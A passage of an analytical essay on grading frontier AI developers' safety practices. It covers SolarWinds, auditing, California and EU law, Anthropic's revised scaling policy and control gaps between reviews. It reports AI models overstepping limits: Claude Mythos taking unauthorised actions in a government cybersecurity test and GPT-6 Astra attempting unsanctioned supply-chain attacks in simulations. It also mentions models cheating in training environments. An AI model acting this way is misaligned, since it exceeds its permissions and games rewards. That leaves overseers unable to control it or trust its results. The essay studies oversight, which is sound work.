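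The agreed facts are therefore the best evidence on what SolarWinds did, and they favour the company. They are much weaker evidence on how well its security worked. SolarWinds used the CSF and by its own account its scores were rising, yet Russian hackers still got a backdoor into its main product. The breach doesn't prove that the scores were worthless, because a foreign intelligence service might also have hacked a company that scored 5 in every category. But a customer could not have inferred from the Security Statement that the risk was low.

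The case also suggests that evidence of conduct is hard to judge, even when there is a lot of it. The SEC investigated for almost three years and, by SolarWinds' count, collected about 150,000 documents. It concluded that the failures were pervasive, then accepted facts that largely contradicted that conclusion. Someone who grades a frontier developer from its website has far less evidence than the SEC had.

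### Whether higher maturity goes with fewer breaches

Finding out whether well-run organisations suffer fewer breaches would require comparing many organisations' practices with their incident records, since a single breach can't show this. US critical infrastructure is the most obvious place to look, because NIST wrote the first CSF for those sectors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has repeatedly asked the agencies responsible for these sectors who uses the CSF and what good it has done.

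According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), only two of the nine agencies that shared responsibility for 16 sectors had developed methods for determining how widely organisations had adopted the CSF. GAO also interviewed twelve organisations, choosing one large and one small or medium organisation at random from each of six high-risk sectors, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO says agencies must fully adopt NIST framework for critical infrastructure protection*. All twelve used the CSF at least partly and reported improvements such as identifying risks and adopting common standards, according to MeriTalk's *Critical Infrastructure Agencies Must Fully Adopt NIST Cyber Framework GAO Says*. These improvements were self-reported and concerned process.

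Two years later, GAO found that agencies had determined the extent of adoption in three sectors, had begun to do so in four, and had taken no steps in the other nine. They had identified resulting improvements in only two sectors. GAO reported that the most concrete was at 146 water utilities, where the Environmental Protection Agency found a 32 per cent increase in the use of recommended security controls. That is better evidence than a policy document because it concerns what the utilities did, but it doesn't show whether they had fewer break-ins.

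When GAO looked at ransomware in 2024, none of the agencies it assessed had determined how many organisations used NIST's ransomware Profile, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Agencies Failure to Oversee Ransomware Protections Threaten White House Goals*. GAO recommended that the Department of Energy find out how far the energy sector had adopted leading practices against ransomware, and still listed that recommendation as open in January 2026. GAO's reviews show that the agencies in the best position to find out whether the CSF prevents breaches have collected very little of the data, which is not evidence that the CSF fails to prevent them.

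*Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) comes closer to a test. The researchers studied 15 organisations in five sectors. At the start, most had many unmanaged devices, powerful access rights concentrated in a few accounts, and patchy records of system activity. The researchers recorded when each organisation introduced a set of controls chosen to fix such weaknesses, then compared the periods before and after. The organisations had fewer incidents afterwards and handled the remaining ones faster.

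This is encouraging, but the study covers only 15 organisations and compares each with its own past. If organisations tend to tighten security after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better anyway. Attackers may also have moved to other targets. The researchers tested particular controls chosen with their own framework, and an organisation could introduce the same controls at Tier 2 or Tier 3. The results therefore support fixing known weaknesses more than using a Tier to predict breaches.

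A larger study that compared organisations would face a different problem. Better security includes better detection, so a well-run company may report more incidents. Suppose one company suffers 20 intrusions in a year and notices five, while another suffers ten and notices eight. The second company would record more intrusions despite having half as many.

Company size can also reverse the apparent relationship between security maturity and breaches, because large companies can afford mature security programmes but are also more attractive targets. The table below shows how many companies in an invented sample of 2,000 suffered a breach in one year.

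| | High maturity | Low maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 160 of 800 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Small companies | 8 of 200 (4%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |
| All companies | 168 of 1,000 (16.8%) | 108 of 1,000 (10.8%) |

Among companies of the same size, those with high maturity have a third fewer breaches. Across the whole sample, high-maturity companies have over 50% more, because most of them are large and large companies have more breaches. A researcher who didn't account for size would wrongly conclude that mature security programmes lead to more breaches. A study can also make policies look more effective than they are, if companies with good records are more willing to share data with researchers and also tend to have impressive policies.

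Higher maturity probably helps somewhat, since a company that regularly finds and fixes weaknesses leaves attackers fewer easy ways in. But this evidence is too weak to support any figure for how much a step up in maturity, or in Tier, reduces breaches.

The record of disasters will be even less informative for frontier developers, because there are few of them and the disasters in question are rare. Suppose nine developers each go five years without a catastrophe, which makes 45 developer-years. If each developer had the same probability *p* of causing one in any year, independently of the others, the chance of this clean record would be (1 − *p*)⁴⁵, which is still 5 per cent when *p* is about 6.4 per cent. So by the usual statistical standard, five years without a catastrophe could not rule out an annual risk of 6 per cent per developer. At 6.4 per cent each, the nine together would have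 about a 45 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in any given year. The same record certainly couldn't show whether developers at Tier 3 are safer than those at Tier 2.

Smaller events are more useful because there are more of them. An assessor could count successful attacks on a developer's filters, attempts to steal its models, or times staff used a model before the required tests. To compare these counts, she would need an auditor to ensure that each developer looks equally hard for such events and counts them in the same way.

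### What auditors could find out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors secure access to a developer's confidential information, such as model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. The auditors would check whether the developer's claims are true and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, because testing a model in isolation can miss risks that come from the people and computers around it.

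The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much trust an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can mainly vouch for particular systems. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. They think the most advanced developers should soon aim higher, for AAL-2. It requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a fuller assessment of risks across the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

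An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit deserves, so it doesn't raise a company's Tier. An AAL-2 audit might establish quite firmly that a developer is at Tier 1. It helps with grading because it can settle whether a developer graded "Tier 2, possibly Tier 3" is at Tier 2 or Tier 3.

Even with full access, an auditor usually has to work from samples. Suppose a developer gives 400 internal teams access to its newest model, and its framework requires each team to keep a record of use, but 20 teams don't. An auditor who checks 20 teams at random has about a one in three chance of finding no violation. If she checks 60, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. She must then decide whether 5 per cent non-compliance is consistent with "implemented as intended". The dispute over SolarWinds' passwords was much like this, because the company had a policy and enforced it, but there were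 exceptions. How much an exception matters depends on what it exposes, and a weak password on a server that distributes updates is a serious one.

The auditor would have to test controls to learn whether they work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own measures and criteria, not just confirm tests the company selected. An auditor could then hire skilled people to attack the filters for a month and report how often the attacks succeeded. That success rate would be much better evidence about risk than a record that staff had completed the company's own test, though it still wouldn't give the probability of a catastrophe.

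Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, the surrounding software or users' behaviour can make a correct conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one fails. They would examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitor the fastest-changing systems continuously. A management Tier based on an audit would need the same treatment, though a governance Tier would probably last longer.

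Today's arrangements are weaker. Developers that let outsiders see confidential information mostly do so under individual contracts, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. METR's review of Anthropic, for example, covered only one section of one report. If developers choose and pay their auditors, they may also look for lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body to oversee the auditors. They also acknowledge that auditing could become a checkbox exercise. If it did, an assessor relying on the audits would again be grading paperwork.

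Confidential audits address one objection to public disclosure. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from SEC v. SolarWinds Motion to Dismiss Hearing* reports that industry critics argued during the case that forcing companies to publish their weaknesses would help hackers and discourage honest internal discussion. An auditor can give the full report to the board, and in some cases to a regulator, and publish a summary that leaves out anything an attacker could use.

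### Whether fines for broken promises favour vague ones

California and the European Union now give some safety frameworks legal force. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer writes most of the rules in its own framework, which must also cover internal use. The developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of the framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

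The EU's AI Act imposes obligations directly on companies whose general-purpose AI poses systemic risks. A company can demonstrate that it complies by signing the Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria for risk management. The company still writes the framework, but because the Code sets the criteria, a regulator can find the framework inadequate before the company has broken any promise in it.

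The California approach gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for cyberattack ability before anyone outside the test team uses it, and another promises to test its models "as appropriate". If engineers at both companies start using a new model a day before the tests, the first company has broken its framework and the second can argue that it hasn't, even though the first may well be the more careful company.

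The SolarWinds ruling concerned securities law, but it shows that specific statements about security can carry more legal risk than vague ones. The judge dismissed the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts because these were too general to mislead a reasonable investor. The claims about the company's Security Statement survived. In it, SolarWinds had told customers, for example, that its password policy covered "all applicable information systems, applications, and databases".

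The $1 million fine is probably too small to influence wording much, since a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that amount in less than an hour. The total could grow if a court treated every model or every missed test as a separate violation, but it is unclear whether one would. Private lawsuits, bad publicity and the wish to keep options open probably matter more to executives. Vague wording was also common before the law took effect in January 2026. Most of the companies that SaferAI scored had already used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development.

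The fines could still help keep such phrases in place. Researchers could check by scoring the frameworks again with SaferAI's fixed method to see whether firm commitments have become rarer. They would have to separate the effect of California's law from that of the Code of Practice, which may push the same companies towards more detail.

SaferAI gives higher scores for firm commitments, so companies have some reason to be specific. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability, and see this as part of the accountability a framework should provide. They also point out that an auditor who checks a company's actual practice can hold it to account even if its public promises are loose. A legislature could penalise companies whose frameworks lack required content, so that vagueness carries a risk too, and reduce fines for violations that a company finds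 and reports itself.

Lenience for self-reported violations matters because a company's own record of its failures is often the most useful evidence about its conduct. The SEC built part of its case against SolarWinds on the company's internal scorecards. If developers conclude that a candid score of 1 will be used against them in a lawsuit, some will stop recording such scores, and an assessor will have no good way to distinguish them from developers that had no failures to record.

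## Grading against a standard the developer sets and can change

A frontier developer can keep every promise in its safety framework and still expose the public to a great deal of risk, because it decides how much risk the framework permits. It can also rewrite the framework when a promise becomes burdensome. It could permit a high level of risk or drop a promise without losing its Tier.

### Acceptable to whom?

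In its guide to the Tiers, NIST advises leaders to choose Tiers that reduce cybersecurity risks to levels "acceptable to the organization". This is sensible for a bakery. If the owner accepts a small chance of losing a week's orders, she bears most of the loss herself and can change her mind after a bad week. But if a developer's model helps someone release a pathogen, the victims had no say in accepting the risk, nobody can undo the harm, and the company's own cost-benefit analysis can leave out most of the victims' losses.

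Suppose developer A accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and developer B accepts 1 in 100,000. Each sets its thresholds to match, tests on schedule, prepares its controls early and stays just within its limit. Both could earn Tier 4, even though over ten years A has about a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and B about 0.01 per cent. Tier 4 is probably easier for A to reach, because its controls don't have to reduce risk as much.

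Outsiders can't make this comparison for real developers. Stelling and colleagues checked whether developers state a risk tolerance, ideally as a probability and a severity of harm, and every developer scored below 25 per cent. The frameworks often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition. A developer that states no tolerance still has one, implied by the controls it pays for and the launches it approves, but outsiders have to guess what it is.

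A numerical risk tolerance also makes it easier to notice when a developer relaxes its standards. If a developer raised its limit from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 1,000, anyone could see the change. It is much harder to tell whether a developer has relaxed its standards when it replaces a promise of "acceptable" risk with a promise of risk that the benefits justify.

### Whether the law could set the tolerance

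A defender of the Tiers can reply that the organisation needn't be the one to set the standard. NIST already expects legal mandates to influence the choice of Tier. A hospital can't accept whatever risk it likes to its patients' records, because privacy law sets a minimum level of protection. A government could likewise limit the risk that a frontier developer may impose on the public, and the developer's Tier would then describe how rigorously it works to stay within a limit it didn't choose.

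This answer is good in principle, but current AI law supplies only part of what it needs. California's SB 53 defines how severe a catastrophe must be, by number of deaths or amount of damage, and leaves the developer to decide how likely one may be. Companies also define their own risk tiers under the European Union's Code of Practice.

A regulator would struggle to enforce a legal risk tolerance of "no more than 1 in a million per year", because nobody knows how to measure such a probability for a frontier model. It could instead set pairs of measurable conditions, as Stelling and colleagues want developers to do for themselves. For example, if a model passes a certain test of virology skills, its filters must withstand a month of attempts by a hired team of experts to get past them. The developer would have to explain why meeting the second condition keeps the risk within the tolerance,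 and stop developing or deploying the model if it couldn't meet that condition.

Anthropic accepts much of this argument. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it wrote that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. In November 2026 its chief executive, Amodei, proposed legislation including audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Under his plan, legislators would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

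Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to Amodei's earlier essay on the subject by asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. For now, developers do mostly police themselves, and an assessor who awards a Tier is grading them against their own risk tolerance.

### What Anthropic changed about pausing

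Tier 4 organisations adapt to incidents and new threats. But a developer might drop a rule because experience showed that it didn't work, or because the rule was about to cost a lot of money, and it can describe either change as adaptation. Anthropic's policy is a good test case because it was the first of its kind, many companies modelled theirs on it, and it no longer contains its most famous promise.

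Under that promise, if a model reached a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and deployment until they were. In the policy's October 2024 change log, the company still referred to "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

The promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes how it grew. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed a threshold, or would soon pass it, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to act.

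Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic pauses, unless the exception applies. | Anthropic has no general duty to pause. |
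| Role of competitors | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones. | It promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead, or if all relevant rivals have strong safety measures. |
| Security against theft by states | It plans to require this for more capable models. | It recommends this to the industry. |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required |
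| Public reporting | It reports on capabilities and safeguards. | It also assesses overall risk every three to six months, and publishes a roadmap of non-binding goals. |

The remaining promises to delay apply only to extremely capable models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. They also apply only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the most likely situation and the one where people would most want somebody to slow down.

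Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and could go lower if its rivals did. Now it starts from a lower level and goes higher if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Because the old exception was so broad, the two policies might lead to the same decision. But the old policy would have required Anthropic to claim an exception to a well-known promise, while the new one only requires it to explain itself in a report.

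### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic's main argument was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had found the thresholds ambiguous in two and a half years of using the policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

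Anthropic also found that governments were moving slowly, and that some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged the highest of its own security standards "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future requirements to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

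Williams and Freund report another reason, which may be the best one. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold could force a company to stop work, its staff have a strong incentive to find that the model hasn't crossed it. Any framework with strict thresholds has this problem. Removing the penalty is one solution, but Anthropic could also have kept it and let someone outside the company decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

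Competition clearly mattered too. Firstpost reports that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Competition may be a good reason, but one would also expect it to make a promise inconvenient to keep.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and that its requirements had changed "somewhat when inconvenient".

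Williams and Freund were also rather negative at first. They thought Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have caused more of an outcry than reporting a high risk and deploying anyway. They also worried that other companies would weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

They became more positive after studying the details. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They valued the new risk reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they thought Anthropic could have made more binding promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

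Honesty is a good reason to drop an empty promise, but it doesn't excuse the years in which Anthropic benefited from a promise that many people took to be binding. Williams and Freund say the company gave this impression and failed to correct it. When any developer's framework contains a firm commitment, an assessor should therefore ask how easily the developer could withdraw it.

### The Center for AI Safety's statement

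The dispute returned in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about and of using "safety branding" to appeal to investors, employees and the public. The signatories also say the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

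According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, CAIS cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral pause commitments. It also objected to Anthropic's pitch to investors and its lobbying on AI safety bills. CAIS published the statement the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, in an offering that raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks.

The word "quietly" is somewhat unfair, because Anthropic explained the new policy in a long public post on the day it took effect. The signatories range from campaigners for an AI pause to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. That range shows that distrust of the company is widespread, but it isn't evidence of why Anthropic changed its policy.

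Two of the statement's signatories, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, lead the Future of Life Institute, whose index gives Anthropic the highest grade of any developer. The grade and the statement are compatible, since the statement is mainly about how much risk the company takes.

### Rules that depend on competitors

Anthropic isn't alone in tying its safeguards to those of its rivals. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

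The reasoning is sound for a single release. If criminals can already get a dangerous model elsewhere, a second one that is equally dangerous adds less harm than the first did. But risk can compound over repeated releases. Suppose each developer promises that its next model will be at most 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one on the market. After eight releases, the risk could be 1.1⁸, or about 2.1, times its starting level without any developer breaking its promise.

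Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy partly guards against this with rules that would make a gradual slide easier to see but wouldn't stop it. If Anthropic relies heavily on its rivals' risks to justify going ahead, the decision needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. When risk across the industry is high, the company must also compare its controls with its rivals' and describe what it has done to warn the public.

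Comparisons with competitors can also raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar or lower cost, but it doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime.

### Pausing without a promise

Anthropic has slowed down several times since it dropped its promise. Nolan (2026) reports that it paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer after two incidents. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company used the pause to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments where its models train. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams.

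Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI had already weakened its promise to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the stronger promise was evidently not necessary for the pause.

But a pause that no rule requires is harder for outsiders to predict or check. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said in mid-August that it was not slowing development broadly, even though it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The public learned about the paused training around the start of September.

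In November, Anthropic went further and delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei writes that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He also announced that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

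Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The delay can be a real sacrifice for one company and still make little difference to the world, especially as Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues.

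These measures are better evidence of rigour than a clause in a policy, because Anthropic gave something up before anything had gone wrong. They also weaken its February argument that it couldn't commit to stopping alone, since it unilaterally delayed a model nine months later. A six-week delay is very different from an open-ended pause that might last until Anthropic's security could withstand a foreign intelligence service. But the company could have promised something in between, such as a delay of up to three months whenever its safeguards were late.

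Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a kind of risk tolerance, but nobody outside the company could tell when it had reached that point. The January restart raises a similar problem. Amodei says Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" before training the next model. Outsiders would need to know which tests the company had to pass, and see the results, to judge whether it had met that standard.

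### Four checks on a revised framework

Stelling and colleagues point out that without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible revision from a weaker commitment. An assessor could ask four questions about each revision:

- **Change log.** Did the developer list every important change, including deletions, and say which ones loosen the rules?
- **Evidence.** What does it know now that it didn't know when it wrote the rule, and does that support this particular change?
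- **Timing.** How close were its models to the threshold?
- **Outside review.** Did someone independent examine the change, and publish any objections, before it took effect?

A looser rule can do well on these checks. In October 2024, Anthropic extended one of its deadlines for a full round of tests from three months to six. It explained in the change log that the shorter deadline had made teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones. The company could hardly have known this without trying the shorter deadline. An assessor would still want to see whether the tests improved.

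A change from May 2025 looks worse. Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, its standard for protecting models that might help make biological weapons, so that its security measures no longer had to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that misuse by many people through gaps in the model's filters was a greater danger than theft by a few employees. That may well be true, but Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect for the first time that same month, and a company needs an independent opinion more than usual when it relaxes a requirement just as it has to meet it.

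The February 2026 revision gets a mixed result. Its change log is poor. Anthropic had promised to record the differences between versions there, but its entry for version 3.0 is only two sentences, which call the update a comprehensive rewrite and link to the announcement. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for several other versions but lists none for this one. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might not have helped much, but a list of deletions would have. Williams and Freund noticed that the revision had removed, without explanation, nuclear and radiological weapons and references to cyberattacks, though cyberattacks had never been a formal category.

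The ambiguous biology tests and RAND's report are good reasons to rewrite the thresholds and the most demanding security requirements, but weaker reasons to drop the promise to pause. Anthropic relied mainly on a forecast about its competitors to justify dropping it, and the old exception already covered the situation Anthropic feared.

The timing was acceptable but not ideal. Anthropic revised the policy "before we reach these higher levels", which is much better than revising it with a finished model waiting for release. But it also wrote that its models had in some cases clearly approached the thresholds. METR's later disagreement with the company over the early warning threshold for automated research also suggests that they were close. The company could probably see in February that its promise might soon become hard to keep.

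The policy doesn't require outside review of a revision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Each year it commissions outsiders to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but that check wouldn't show whether the procedures had become weaker.

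Anthropic learned something from its old policy and also loosened it. An assessor shouldn't count the revision as evidence for Tier 4, but the revision wouldn't necessarily lower the company's grade either. The rewritten Tiers require a framework to state what happens after a model crosses a threshold, and a promise to publish a report technically satisfies that requirement. An assessor could fix this weakness in the rubric by requiring a consequence that restricts training, use or release.

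Developers could make their revisions easier to trust by announcing any loosening 60 days ahead and applying the old rules to every model already in training. A company could then still correct a bad rule, but it couldn't loosen one so that a model it was about to launch would pass. Changes that only tighten or clarify the rules could take effect immediately. That exemption would matter because revisions can be frequent. Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026.

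## Why a Tier can stay the same while risk rises

A developer can leave its framework alone, follow every rule in it and still expose the public to more risk in December than in June, because its models became more capable in between. Its Tier wouldn't register the change. The argument has three premises:

1. A Tier describes how an organisation decides what to do about risk and how it carries out those decisions.
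2. The risk at any given time depends on whether the controls in place work for the model in use.
3. Models can become much more capable between two reviews while the organisation goes on making decisions in the same way.

The first two premises alone show that developers at the same Tier can pose very different risks. One may have a model that could hardly help a criminal even if every filter failed, while another has a model that could break into a power company. Adding the third premise shows that a single developer can also go from having the first kind of model to having the second without changing Tier.

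The second premise concerns the control gap, which is how far a model in use exceeds what its controls have been shown to handle. A new model can widen the gap, and so can new attack methods, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Bengio and colleagues found in late 2025 that evidence on how well safeguards work in practice was limited, partly because developers build and release models too fast for anyone to test the safeguards under realistic conditions.

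Good results on an old model are also weak evidence about a new one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises before its release, with its misuse filters off. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

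As for the third premise, the amount of work to review can jump, as can the models' abilities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how its reviews fell behind on reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards. If a model can cheat at these tasks, it may learn to cheat elsewhere. Anthropic had extended automated review to every environment, but a person still had to settle each warning, and by spring 2026 staff were producing environments faster than the system could vet them. In April the company froze changes for about a month and rebuilt the process. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using.

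An assessor who visited in January and again in late March would probably have found the same rule, that every environment gets a review, and given the same grade both times. But by the second visit the rule had become much harder to carry out well. Anthropic suspects that flaws the reviews missed contributed to some of the incidents that summer.

### An invented developer with six-monthly reviews

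Consider a hypothetical developer at Tier 3, with invented numbers. It reviews its models every six months. It needs four months to build and test a new control, and its models' capability doubles in the same time. Staff always use the newest version. Midway between two reviews, that version crosses the capability threshold for cyberattacks, beyond which the existing controls are inadequate.

Staff discover this at the next review, three months late, when the model is already at about 1.7 times the threshold. They start work on a new control that day, as the framework requires, and finish it four months later. By then the model in use is at about 3.4 times the threshold. If the next review is *w* months away when the model crosses, the control takes *c* months and capability doubles every *d* months, the model ends up at

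2^((*w* + *c*)/*d*)

times the threshold. Here that is 2^(7/4), or about 3.4. If capability doubled every two months instead, it would be 2^(7/2), or about 11. The result also depends on luck, because the model might cross the threshold just before a review or just after one.

| When the model crosses the threshold | Months until the control works | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
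|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before a review | 4 | 1.5 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Midway between reviews | 7 | 2 times | 3.4 times | 11 times |
| Just after a review | 10 | 2.7 times | 5.7 times | 32 times |

The developer has a threshold, a fixed trigger for its tests and a rule about what happens next, and its staff follow all of them and meet every deadline. The developer is at Tier 3 before the model crosses the threshold and stays there for the next seven months, at every speed in the table.

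The new control may not even close the gap. If the engineers designed it for the model they measured at the review, they built it for 1.7 times the threshold. The model now in use is at twice that level, or four times at the faster speed. To close the gap, the engineers would have to design for the model they expect to have in four months, which is one reason the rewritten Tier 4 requires forecasts.

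Suppose the developer stops using the model, and stops training it further, as soon as the review finds the problem. From that day, nobody uses the model without adequate controls, whether capability was doubling every four months or every two. Training has to stop too, because otherwise the developer will have replaced the model by the time the control for it is ready. Staff will still have used the model without adequate controls for the three months before the review. To prevent that, the developer would have to test each version before anyone uses it. If it tests every version first and stops whenever it finds a problem, staff never use a model without adequate controls, and faster progress only means that the developer has to stop more often.

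So the size of the gap depends heavily on whether the developer stops. Two developers at Tier 3 can differ on this, since a framework can specify what a developer does after crossing a threshold without requiring it to stop.

The illustration simplifies capability to a single number. A model at twice the threshold could be less than twice as dangerous or much more, because the extra ability might be useless to someone who wants to make a pathogen, or it might supply the one step he couldn't do himself. The multiples show how far the model has moved beyond what anyone tested the controls against.

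### How the invented numbers compare with real ones

The best-known estimates of the pace come from METR, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025, METR estimated that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, it estimated a doubling time of a little over four months since 2023. The four-month assumption is therefore realistic for that measure, which mostly covers software work. The two-month assumption is faster than either estimate and is better read as a stress test.

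Both estimates predate the models of late 2026. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult cyber range (a simulated network for hacking exercises) that AISI had built. This suggests that progress in hacking hasn't slowed much, but it doesn't give a doubling time. It also makes the gap harder to measure, because once a model beats the hardest test, the result doesn't show how much more the model can do.

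Six months between reviews is at the slow end of current practice. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a system card with each new model. Taking four months to put a control in place also looks slow if the control is of a familiar kind. After an incident in July 2026, AISI took about two months to tighten internet access and add live monitoring to its tests. Anthropic's summer pause to add similar monitoring lasted several weeks, although some of its training environments stayed paused longer.

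Suppose reviews come every three months and a control takes two months to put in place. A model that crosses the threshold midway between reviews gets its control three and a half months later. If capability doubles every four months, it will by then be about 1.8 times the threshold. If it doubles every two months, it will be back at 3.4 times the threshold. A developer that halves all its delays therefore only offsets a doubling in the speed of progress.

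AI might also shorten the delays. Anthropic used Claude, its family of models, to examine 9.2 million records of its models' actions, which would have taken people years. If controls get faster to build as models improve, the gap could stay small even with rapid progress. But the same models help staff produce more environments, agents and code that somebody has to check.

### Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos is the clearest recent case of a sudden jump. According to the Future of Life Institute, it found vulnerabilities in virtually every major operating system and browser and could write working exploits for them without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic restricted access to the model. In June 2026 it publicly released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended, citing national security. The government apparently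 trusted the safeguards less than Anthropic did, though it acted under export rules and may have had other reasons.

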